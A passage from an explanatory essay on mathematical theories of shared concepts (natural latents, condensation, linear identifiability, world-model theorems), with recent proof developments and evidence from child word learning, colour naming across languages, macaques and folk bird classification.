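One repair is to use only "resampled" latents, which Wentworth and Lorell build by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, Alice's resampled latent nearly always contains the message and Bob's nearly always contains noise. The contents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value of the latent would imply about the observables. In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound for resampled latents to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. The bound grows with the number of observables, and they called it mediocre.

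A later theorem covers agents who average several models. If a latent stays natural as the weights on the models change, it is approximately natural under each model separately. Neither Alice's latent nor Bob's meets this condition, because with equal weights on a working and a broken channel, both have errors of about half a million bits.

A reader suggested that realistic agents would keep the two possibilities separate rather than average them, just as people with two incompatible theories usually keep both and try to find out which is right. Alice and Bob would then each have one model of a working channel and one of a broken channel. They would share all their concepts and disagree only about which model applied. This seems the most convincing answer to the example, but it requires agents to recognise when they are dealing with a mixture, and the theorem does not guarantee that they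 will.

### A version based on shortest programs

Another way to avoid the problem is to do without the agents' probabilities. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a July 2024 post, does this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

The title refers to a customer in a foreign bar who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender brings another drink, and it is what the customer expected. The two have agreed on a category from a single example.

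The data are strings x₁, …, xₙ, one for each drink. In place of entropy, the theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The conditions become:

- Mediation: a string Λ, together with a separate note φᵢ for each drink, is very nearly the shortest description of all the data, where a fixed computer rebuilds each xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ.
- Redundancy: for every drink, a string Λ′ together with some note φ′ᵢ is very nearly the shortest description of that drink alone.

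If the two descriptions exceed the shortest possible length by at most ε and ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(x) is the complexity of the data as a whole. The O allows for a constant factor. So a fairly short program computes Λ′ from Λ, and if both strings are natural, each yields the other.

Suppose eight drinks fall into three kinds. Drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 share another, drinks 6 and 8 share a third, and drinks of different kinds share no information. The only way to sort them is to put any two drinks that share information in the same kind, so the customer and the bartender will find the same kinds and almost the same latent for each. To make a new drink of one kind, the bartender combines that kind's latent with fresh random detail.

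Alice and Bob no longer disagree about the channel in this setting. If both have seen the million-bit message go in and come out unchanged, the message is a natural latent for both of them. If they have seen unrelated noise come out instead, the empty latent is natural for both.

In exchange, the agents must see the same data, use the same reference computer, and share any background knowledge they rely on. A reader objected that requiring the same data hardly counts as a way around the need for agreement. The objection is fair for people and AI systems, since nobody has read everything a large language model has read. The most egregious simplification in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, by its own account, is that both parties see every drink, already divided into separate items. No program can calculate K(x) in general, so a real agent can only approximate these latents, and the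 short program that translates between them might take an extremely long time to run.

### Latents with randomness of their own

A reader gave an example of a stochastic natural latent in reply to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell. On a cold morning, a bathroom mirror may fog up and a person may get goose pimples. Suppose that someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the skin from the mirror. Suppose also that someone who has seen either the mirror or the skin learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the other. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, even though neither the mirror nor the skin is enough to determine its exact value.

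Stochastic redundancy requires I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) to be small, so that once either observable is known, the other adds little information about Λ. This condition is weaker than the deterministic one, and a natural latent with an unrelated die roll attached still meets it. If Alice's latent includes such a die roll, Bob has no reason to know the result, so the guarantee of translation fails for her latent as a whole.

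In the mirror example, the fix is to keep only whether it is cold enough for fog. You can tell this from either observable, provided fog and goose pimples start at about the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a similar fix always exists, so that wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly, because the largest feature that the two observables share exactly is then a deterministic natural latent.

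Approximation makes the problem much harder. Suppose 32 coins have biases that run in equal steps from 0 to 1, and are labeled in order with five-digit binary numbers. Someone picks a coin and flips it in two batches of 200. Either batch is good evidence of the label's first digit but poor evidence of its last. Dropping the last digits improves redundancy but harms mediation, because the shorter label explains less of what the batches share. The conjecture requires that a good compromise exist in every case.

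#### The proof that failed

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, ideally one in which the error grew by no more than a factor of two or three. They announced their own in August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They first resampled the latent, discarding its value and drawing a new one using only the first observable, which made one redundancy error zero. They then improved the latent as far as possible and merged any values that had become indistinguishable.

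The argument relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, also from 2025, that resampling multiplies the redundancy error by at most nine. To prove it, the paper first shrank all the errors together by replacing the latent with a meaningless constant most of the time. It then treated the tiny errors as squared distances in ordinary geometry. Three steps of length √ε cover at most 3√ε, and squaring that gives 9ε.

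Researchers Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw in October after about 20 hours' work studying the proof in the hope of tightening it. The geometric treatment is valid only if the ratio of the probabilities being compared is close to 1. Shrinking the probabilities doesn't ensure this, because it might turn 0.01 and 0.02 into 0.00001 and 0.00002, which are very close together but still differ by a factor of two.

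They also had a numerical counterexample, in which resampling multiplied the error by more than ten. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and attributed them to rounding. Further work with Lorell showed that the factor could be arbitrarily large. At that point Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that they had found "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

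They were too pessimistic. The flaw did not affect the theorems in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper, because they concern deterministic latents from the start. But it reopened the question of whether those theorems cover cases where only a stochastic latent is available. At the end of October, Lorell proved that resampling works if errors are measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that never exceeds 1 bit. The proof left open whether the conjecture held for the measure used in the other theorems.

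Gillen and Harwood's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reported a long search for counterexamples to the conjecture. The worst case they found had a deterministic error about 1.82 times the stochastic error. They also tried to build a proof on three simple latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of the first observable and a copy of the second. A reader showed that these three are not enough. If two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits and nothing else, the shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the simple latents has an error of k bits.

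#### The proof that a computer checked

Gillen and Harwood guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the matter in a year or two. It took seven months. In August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models, Lorell released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, the theorem states that some deterministic latent Γ satisfies

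I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)]

for every latent Λ, with C = 1771.

A checked proof can still prove the wrong statement, but here another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and then used Lorell's files to prove that version too. Lorell did not write the proof out in prose because it is very convoluted, so it has given people little insight into why the theorem is true.

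Contributors using AI models soon cut C to 698 and then to 96. It cannot fall below 1.948, because for some observables even the best deterministic latent does that much worse. Lorell hopes for a final value between two and five. There is now also a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

The size of C matters in practice. Suppose Carol's coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The coin's exact bias mediates perfectly between the batches, and each batch gives about half a bit of information about the bias beyond what the other gives, so the stochastic errors sum to about 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. But the batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so a constant latent already has a total error of just that amount. For this coin, the theorem improves on the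 constant only if C is below about 3.9. Even with C = 96, the theorem is useful when the errors are very small, since a stochastic total of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic total below 0.1 bits.

#### A stronger version that is false

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one if a smaller redundancy error offsets it. Another contributor wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and its redundancy error is still at most a fixed multiple. Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, produced a counterexample to this stronger result.

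Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that is flipped 11% of the time. Knowing either one leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the other, so X and Y share 0.5 bits of information. Take a latent that reveals X at random 10% of the time and is otherwise blank. When it is blank, it explains none of the information X and Y share, so its mediation error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 bits. Its redundancy errors add up to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 bits, because someone who has seen only Y still has 0.5 bits of uncertainty about X in the 10% of cases where the latent reveals it.

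A deterministic latent has to sort the four combinations of X and Y into groups. Putting them all in one group gives a constant, whose mediation error of 0.5 bits is just over the limit of 0.45. Any other sorting creates redundancy error. Four pairs of combinations agree on X or on Y, and separating such a pair adds 0.25 bits of redundancy error, because somebody who sees only the shared value can't tell which group applies. The four pairs form a ring, so any division into groups separates at least two of them and gives an error of at least 0.5 bits, ten times the stochastic latent's 0.05. If the stochastic latent revealed X one time in a hundred, the ratio would be a hundred, so no fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's redundancy error is always enough to allow a deterministic one.

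There is no such gap in the sum of the errors, which is 0.5 bits for all three latents: 0.45 + 0.05 for the stochastic latent, 0.5 + 0 for the constant, and 0 + 0.5 for a copy of X. The stochastic latent is a random mixture of the other two. Mixing gives it an intermediate mediation error that no deterministic latent can match, but does not lower the total. Even the stronger version would hold in this example if it allowed another 0.05 bits of mediation error, because the constant would then qualify.

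## Other mathematical accounts of shared concepts

A natural latent is a single variable, but things often share information in patterns that no single variable captures. Suppose the artist with the coloured lines makes three pictures. She draws the same green lines on all three, the same blue lines on only the first two, and different random purple lines on each. The three pictures have no natural latent, because anything that explains all their similarities must include the blue lines, and nobody can work out the blue lines from the third picture.

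In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published condensation, a theory that handles such cases by allowing many latents at once. In machine-learning theory, one line of work on shared concepts studies networks that make the same predictions, and another studies agents that can achieve many different goals.

### One latent for every group of observables

Condensation allows one latent for every non-empty group of observables. The latent Y_A holds information about the observables in group A. Most of these latents are usually empty. It must be possible to rebuild each observable exactly from the latents of all the groups that contain it. In the example, Y₁₂₃ holds the green lines, Y₁₂ holds the blue lines, and Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ hold the purple lines on each sheet. Y₁₃ and Y₂₃ are empty.

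The same information could go into the latents in many other ways, so Eisenstat scores each arrangement by how much someone has to read to answer a question. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. A notebook on differential equations should have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject had its own copy of the equations, the clerk would have to fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both.

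In the mathematical version, a question is about a group of observables, B, and the score is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | the latents of all larger groups that contain A),

where the sum runs over every group A that overlaps B. Each latent counts only for what it adds to the latents above it, because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always fetches the more general ones too. The score can never be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in question. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its score equals H(X_B) for every group B.

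Suppose the green lines carry 10 bits, the blue lines 4 bits, and the purple lines 6 bits per sheet. Three ways of arranging the information then have these scores, in bits:

| Arrangement | Picture 3 | Pictures 1 and 2 | All three pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour, as above | 16 | 26 | 32 |
| One latent per picture | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Everything in one latent | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The first arrangement has the lowest possible score in every column, and it is a perfect condensation. Ordinary data compression minimizes only the score in the last column, where a single jumbled latent scores just as low.

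### When two condensations agree

*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains Eisenstat's two conditions for a perfect condensation. First, each observable alone must be enough to work out every latent that contributes to it. Second, the latents must form a Bayes net in which each latent's parents are the latents of larger groups that contain its own group. These conditions serve the same purpose as redundancy and mediation do for a natural latent.

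Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables. Eisenstat proved that, for any group A of these observables, Alice's latent for A and all her latents above it are together a function of Bob's corresponding latents, and vice versa.

The blue lines show why. Alice can read them off the first picture, and Bob can rebuild that picture from his latents for it, so those latents determine the blue lines. His latents for the second picture determine them too. Given the latents that the two pictures have in common, Y₁₂ and Y₁₂₃, the rest of Bob's latents for one picture are independent of the rest for the other. The common latents must therefore determine the blue lines, since the remaining latents share no other information. For larger groups, the argument adds one observable at a time.

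The theorem matches bundles because single latents may not match. Alice might record where the blue lines are on the sheet, while Bob records where they are relative to the green lines. Both condensations are perfect, but finding the blue lines on the sheet from Bob's record also requires knowing where the green lines are, which is in the latent above.

### Thirty-six points in four clusters

Gillen and Chiang work through a larger example with a sequence of 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, which lie in two groups of two. All the clusters have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. They compare three models of these points:

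- An autoregressive model predicts each point from all the points before it. Its score for the first point is perfect. But a question about the last point alone requires reading everything, because the model builds that point from the other 35.
- A generative network turns one random vector into all 36 points at once. Its score is good only for a question about the whole set.
- A hierarchical model has one latent for the shape, two for the centres of the groups, four for the centres of the clusters and one for the remaining detail of each point.

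A set of 36 observables has nearly 69 billion subsets, and the hierarchical model needs a latent for only 43 of them. Answering a question about one point requires reading four latents. A question about two points requires five if they are in the same cluster and seven if they are in different groups.

The hierarchical model's scores are good but not perfect. The excess is the uncertainty about the latents that remains after seeing the points in question. A single point gives a fair idea of where its cluster's centre is but almost no information about whether the clusters are round or stretched, so the shape latent adds nearly log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of excess to any question about one point.

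Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect scores. Some of the information in one of Alice's latents may be in neighbouring latents in Bob's model, so the theorem recovers her latent from a somewhat wider set of his. The remaining uncertainty about her latent depends on how well the observables determine it and how far Bob's latents depart from the Bayes net.

### Natural latents inside a condensation

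The theories of condensation and natural latents are closely related, and Gillen and Chiang proved results in both directions.

We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by using it as the latent for the whole set of observables, putting each observable in its own latent, and leaving the rest empty. This at most doubles the error. If Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent over the same observables, both constructions are perfect condensations, so Eisenstat's theorem applies to their latents for the whole set. No latents are above these, so each determines the other. Agreement between natural latents is therefore a special case of agreement between condensations.

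Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes less about Bob than about Alice, since Bob's latent only has to mediate. The argument about the blue lines has the same asymmetry. It requires only Alice's latent to be recoverable from single observables, and only Bob's latents to satisfy the independence condition.

In the other direction, we can start with any set of observables in a condensation and collect every latent that contributes to more than one of them. This collection approximately mediates between the observables, and an observer can recover it with any one observable left out, which is the weaker form of redundancy from 2023. For the three pictures, the collection is the green and blue lines, and an observer can recover both from any two pictures. The collection is a natural latent in the strict sense only if there is almost no information that some of the observables share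 and others lack, a condition that the blue lines break.

For a pair of observables the condition always holds, because anything they share is in both. A perfect condensation therefore contains an exact natural latent for every pair of observables, although that latent may be a constant. So condensation doesn't avoid the scarcity of exact natural latents. It does add a way to organise many overlapping natural latents, which everyday concepts such as "dog" and "animal" probably require.

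Demski points out that some sets of observables have no good condensation. Two fair coin flips and a third bit that records whether they match have no perfect condensation. Any two of these bits are independent, so a perfect condensation could not have a latent that contributes to more than one of them. But the third bit follows from the other two, so three separate latents use 3 bits when 2 would be enough. Demski also objects that the score leaves out the effort of computing an answer from the notebooks, and that the rules about tags and simultaneous questions are hard to justify except by the theorems they make possible.

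### Matching concepts one to one

Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes conditions under which individual latents do match. There must be fairly few latents, and they must roughly satisfy the independence condition. An observer must also be able to recover each latent from any large enough share of the observables it contributes to, which is easier than recovering it from just one. If, in addition, no two latents contribute to nearly the same observables, each of Alice's latents should pair off with one of Bob's. The two latents in a pair carry the same information for someone who knows the latents above them.

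Eisenstat illustrates this with a collection of dice whose biases are unknown. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. With enough observations, spread evenly over the dice, any such condensation would have the biases as its latents. Eisenstat says the example is rather artificial, and the stronger matching results don't yet have a full published statement and proof.

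Without the separation condition, a latent in one agent's model may match only a combination of latents in another's. Suppose someone steps left or right at random every second for a day. Alice's model records the walker's position at the middle of the day, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Bob's model does the same but splits the day at different moments. Both models satisfy the independence condition exactly, but each of Alice's latents is roughly a function of a few of Bob's, such as the positions shortly before and after the moment she recorded, and none corresponds to just one of his. An objective that takes one latent to express in Alice's model may therefore take several in Bob's, which matters when judging how likely an objective is by how few concepts it needs.

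Eisenstat wants to know whether something similar holds for a magnet near its critical temperature, where, at every scale, regions that point one way contain smaller regions that point the other way. Physicists have several ways to summarise such a magnet, but no one has yet proved how far the resulting summaries agree.

### Networks with the same predictions

Identifiability theory is the study of when a model's predictions fix what is inside it, up to some simple change such as rescaling. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from an established positive result. It covers a family of networks that includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. A network in this family turns each input x into a list of M numbers, the vector f(x), and has another vector g(y) for each possible output y. It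 predicts outputs with probability

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

Suppose two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, and their vectors vary in all M directions. Then f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x, where f and f′ are the first and second networks' representations and A is a fixed invertible matrix. Multiplying by A therefore converts the second network's representation of any input into the first's.

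The reason is short. For any reference output y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for M outputs point in independent directions, they give M linear equations that determine f(x). The second network's equations have the same values on the left-hand side, so one matrix converts between f(x) and f′(x). GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible outputs and far fewer dimensions, so it has more than enough outputs.

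The matrix can mix all M numbers together, so the result doesn't identify which combinations of them are concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gets further by assuming that hidden concepts generate both the text so far and the next word, and that the text so far almost completely determines those concepts. The network's vector is then approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives a similar result for next-word prediction. The assumption that the text so far almost completely determines the concepts is close to redundancy, but it covers only one of the two observables, the text so far, and not the next word.

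These results assume identical or ideal predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical predictions are not enough, because two networks' representations can be far from linearly related however small the KL divergence between their predictions.

For example, suppose two classifiers sort photographs into cats, dogs, cars and lorries, and each represents a photograph as an arrow of length 1 on a plane, with one direction for each class. In Alice's classifier, the cat and car arrows point in opposite directions. In Bob's, the dog and car arrows have swapped places, so the cat and car arrows are at right angles. A linear map always sends opposite arrows to opposite arrows, so no linear map can turn Alice's representation into Bob's. Each class's output vector points in the same direction as its arrow, and lengthening the output vectors makes both classifiers more confident.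 At a length of 20, both give the right answer a probability above 99.999999%, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.00000006 bits. Lengthening the output vectors further brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing the arrows.

This disagreement is much smaller than the 50 bits between the agents who differed about a broken channel, but it also does less damage. Anyone who sees Alice's arrow for a photograph can still work out Bob's, so the two representations carry the same information. However, a simple translation between them is no longer guaranteed.

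The two classifiers differ only in how they rank wrong answers, to which both assign almost no probability. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs. If two networks are within ε of each other by this distance, a measure of how far their representations are from a linear match is at most 2Mε. To be that close, the networks must assign similar log-probabilities even to very unlikely outputs. Training doesn't ensure this. Some image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, performed about equally well but had very different representations.

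### Agents that can achieve many goals

The arguments so far assume that agents have accurate predictive models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent which can achieve enough different goals must contain a predictive model, even if it learned only which action to take and has no component built to predict anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal representation of the world.

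The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, that the environment's rules don't change over time, and that at least two actions are available. The agent sees the full state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem doesn't assume anything about how the agent works internally or how it learned.

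The proof uses either-or goals to extract the model. Suppose someone wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. They ask the agent to make the door open either at most 60 times in 100 pulls or more than 60 times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent commits to whichever is more likely. By changing the number 60 and seeing where the agent switches, they can estimate the probability that a pull opens the door.

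If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the error for an outcome with a 50% chance is at most about 0.075. For an outcome with a 1% chance, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned that the outcome can happen. An agent that cares only about the next moment may have learned nothing about these probabilities, since Richens and colleagues also proved that its choices give no useful bound on them.

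In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that makes nearly optimal choices across a large range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which predicts the effects of interventions. Their theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward but none of the other variables that matter to it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

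These theorems support the assumption that capable agents have world models, but give little support to the claim that those models use the same concepts. In the 2025 theorem, the questioner supplies the list of states and expresses every goal in terms of it, and the agent already understands those goals. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains information about which states lead to which, but the agent could organise that information around any latents.

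### What each theory guarantees

The theories differ most in how much they reveal about the difficulty of translating between agents:

| Theory | What it assumes | What it guarantees | How complicated the translation can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | Identical predictions about two observables; one agent's latent is natural and the other's mediates | The second latent determines the first | No limit in the version based on entropy; a short program, which may be very slow, in the version based on shortest programs |
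| Condensation | Identical predictions about all the observables; both condensations are perfect or nearly so | Each latent, taken with those above it, matches its counterpart | No limit in the version based on entropy |
| Linear identifiability | Two networks of the same form with identical predictions and enough variety in their vectors | The representations match as a whole | One matrix multiplication |
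| World-model theorem of 2025 | A finite, unchanging, fully visible environment and near-optimal success at many goals | The agent's choices determine the transition probabilities | An explicit procedure for questioning the agent, with no translation of its internal variables |

Of these accounts, only linear identifiability guarantees an easy translation between two agents' internal representations, and it applies only to networks of one mathematical form, so it doesn't cover a person and a language model. Natural latents and condensation apply to agents of any kind, but computing the translation might be practically impossible. That would be a serious problem for engineers who want to find the concept "dog" inside an AI. It would also be a serious problem for the argument about objectives if the AI couldn't compute the translation either.

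All four also require the agents to start with something in common, whether observables, inputs and outputs, or states. Demski reports that Eisenstat wrote of "given" variables instead of "observable" ones because dividing experience into variables already imposes concepts on it. The theorems show how agents who share some concepts must come to share others, but not where the first shared concepts come from.

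## Evidence from language, cultures and brains

People seem to share many concepts by the time they start to talk. A parent points at an animal and says "dog", and after a few repetitions the child uses the word for other dogs. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as one of the basic arguments for natural abstraction.

### Learning a word from a few examples

A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. The word "dog" sorts them into those that contain a dog and those that don't, but there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort them into two groups. A learner who thought every sorting equally likely would need a label for almost every image. Wentworth and Lorell estimate that people need between one and five labels. They conclude that a child does nearly all the learning before anybody says the word, by looking at the world and noticing patterns that other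 people also notice.

The examples can contribute very little information. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so five labels can single out one category from at most 2^5 = 32 candidates. Pointing at a dog provides more, because most things aren't dogs. If each candidate covers about one in a thousand of the things a child sees, a wrong candidate has about a 1 in 1,000^5 = 10^15 chance of including all five examples. Five examples might then single out one category from about 10^15 candidates, but those are still a tiny fraction of the possible ways to sort things.

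So the child must start with a short list of candidates, but we can't tell from this argument where the list came from. Any learner that generalises has to ignore nearly all the sortings, and two learners could ignore different ones. The list could come from patterns in the environment, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, or from expectations that evolution gave only to humans. Concepts the child has already learned also shorten the list. A child who already recognises animals, heads and legs only has to notice how dogs differ from other animals, though the same question then arises about heads and legs.

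Psychologists call a child's quick first guess at a word's meaning fast mapping. *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* describes an early study by Carey and Bartlett in which children had to infer that the unfamiliar word "chromium" meant an olive colour. *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain* cites several experiments in which three-year-olds remembered a word weeks or even months after a single exposure, and several others with contrary results. According to *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words*, children pick the right object quickly and accurately but do worse when researchers test their memory for the word. "One to five examples" is therefore a better description of a first guess than of lasting knowledge. This hardly affects the argument, because even a thousand examples would be far too few for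 a learner without a short list of possible meanings.

Two biases matter more. One is mutual exclusivity, the assumption that an object has only one name. A child who knows the names for kangaroos, koalas and wombats, and hears "quokka" while looking at those three animals and a fourth, will choose the fourth. This assumption tells the child which object the speaker means, but not which other objects share the name. *Where's the Advantage?* also found that mutual exclusivity helps with the first guess but not with long-term memory.

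The other is the shape bias, children's expectation that a noun covers things of the same shape, rather than the same colour, size or texture. This does tell the child how far to extend a word, so it is an alternative to the claim that the environment supplies the categories. If the bias is inborn, an AI without it might extend words differently. But psychologists disagree about what the bias consists of, and *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* found that it appears only after changes in how children recognise objects, which suggests that they learn at least part of it.

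Researchers can use a neural network to test how much a learner can do without human instincts. In one experiment, they trained a network on video from a camera worn by a single child and the words spoken around him. It learned only which words and images tend to occur together. According to Portside's news account, the network matched a word to the right one of four images 62% of the time, against 25% by chance. For some words, including "apple" and "dog", it recognised examples it had never seen.

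This is good evidence that ordinary experience contains much of the information needed to form these categories. The network had about 250,000 words to learn from, so this isn't evidence of learning from one example. The child's interests also determined where the camera pointed, and adults chose what to name.

### Colour names

If the environment supplies categories, people who speak unrelated languages should have similar ones. Colour is the easiest case to measure, because researchers can show everyone the same samples. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that every language draws its basic colour words from the same eleven categories. Critics objected that 17 of their 20 languages were written languages of industrialised societies, that most were represented by one speaker, and that all the speakers also knew English.

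*Resolving the question of color naming universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) used a much better survey, in which speakers of 110 unwritten languages, an average of 24 per language, named 330 coloured chips. Kay and Regier found the centre of each word's range in a colour space where distances reflect how different colours look. They then added up the distances from each word to the nearest word in every other language. To compare this total with chance, they rotated each language's words around the colour circle by a random amount, which kept the spacing within the language intact. The real words were closer together than in any of 1,000 such random versions. Individual speakers' words were also about two and a half times as likely to centre on a chip central to an English colour word as on any other chip.

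The boundaries vary much more than the centres. Most of the 110 languages have a single word for green and blue, while *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* notes that Italian divides blue into *azzurro* and *blu*. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, remember the difference between two colours better when a Berinmo boundary separates them, but not when an English boundary does. English speakers show the reverse.

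In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colour samples unnamed and agreed on names for few of the rest. But when the researchers pooled everyone's answers, the colour categories common across languages appeared in rough form. In *Why there are no 'colour universals' in language and thought*, Wierzbicka (2008) points out that many languages have no word for "colour", so their speakers can't ask what colour something is.

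One explanation for the similarities is that colour words efficiently divide up the colours people can see. *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (Regier, Kay and Khetarpal, 2007) proposed a model of this kind. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* found that the model works for up to six categories but fails for eleven. A later approach treats a vocabulary as a compressed code that must balance simplicity against accuracy. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports that this approach accounts for much of the variation in colour naming, and shows that Dutch and French names for household containers are also close to the best possible balance.

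In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), networks played a game in which they communicated colours to each other using discrete symbols. Their codes struck about the same balance between simplicity and accuracy as human languages, so human biology isn't necessary for efficiency. But shared concepts require matching categories, and two equally efficient codes can put their boundaries in different places.

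Macaques provide a harder test because they have almost the same colour vision as people but no language. In *The origin of color categories* (2024), Garside, Chang and colleagues showed four macaques a colour, hid it for less than a second, and rewarded them for finding it again among four options. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials with 64 colours. When people do this kind of task, their mistakes drift towards the centres of four shared categories.

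The four monkeys had no colour category in common, though one had a category of its own. Their mistakes at first seemed to reveal two shared categories, peach and teal. If those categories were real, the monkeys should have mistaken outlying colours for central ones more often than the reverse. They made both kinds of mistake about equally often, as they would if the 64 colours were unevenly spaced. Garside and colleagues concluded that shared colour categories depend on something like language.

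This counts against any simple claim that similar senses and a similar world produce similar categories. However, colour is a poor candidate for a natural latent, because hues shade into one another without obvious boundaries. Living things are a fairer test, because kinds such as dogs and cats differ in many ways that go together.

### Names for plants and animals

The biologist Ernst Mayr collected 137 species of birds at one site in New Guinea. As he recalled for the Academy of Achievement, local people had given him names for 136 of them.

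Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, measured this kind of agreement for three unrelated languages. They checked whether each everyday category at the level of "pigeon" or "duck" contained exactly the same local species as a group in a 1974 scientific checklist.

| Language | Where people speak it | Categories that match a scientific group |
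|---|---|---|
| Anindilyakwa | Groote Eylandt, Australia | 55 of 77 (71%) |
| Tlingit | South-east Alaska | 76 of 86 (88%) |
| Zapotec | Oaxaca, Mexico | 51 of 68 (75%) |

These figures are impressive, but the test is fairly lenient. A name that covers only one species counts as a match, and an area often has only one species from a given genus, which leaves wide gaps between local kinds. One mismatch is the Anindilyakwa word *yukwurrijija*, which covers the little eagle, the black falcon and two kites, but not the brown falcon.

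Wilson and Kemp also tested what best predicts whether two species share a name. The 1974 checklist, which relied mainly on visible features and behaviour, predicted this better than the 2023 edition or a family tree that drew on DNA. Adding eleven body measurements, such as weight and beak length, improved the predictions further. For the little eagle and the whistling kite, the estimated probability of a shared name rose from 0.39 to 0.66. A later version of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* covers seven languages and reaches the same conclusions.

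Wilson and Kemp take this as evidence that folk and scientific categories agree because the same human senses produced both, rather than because both reflect the structure of the world. That conclusion seems too strong, because beak length is as much a fact about birds as ancestry is, and any creature that looked at birds could notice it. The results fit the theory of natural latents well, since the latents depend on which observables an agent compares. They also suggest that an AI that reads genomes as easily as photographs would share our categories only up to a point. Quails and buttonquails look alike but aren't closely related, so such an AI might have little use for a category that contained only those two.

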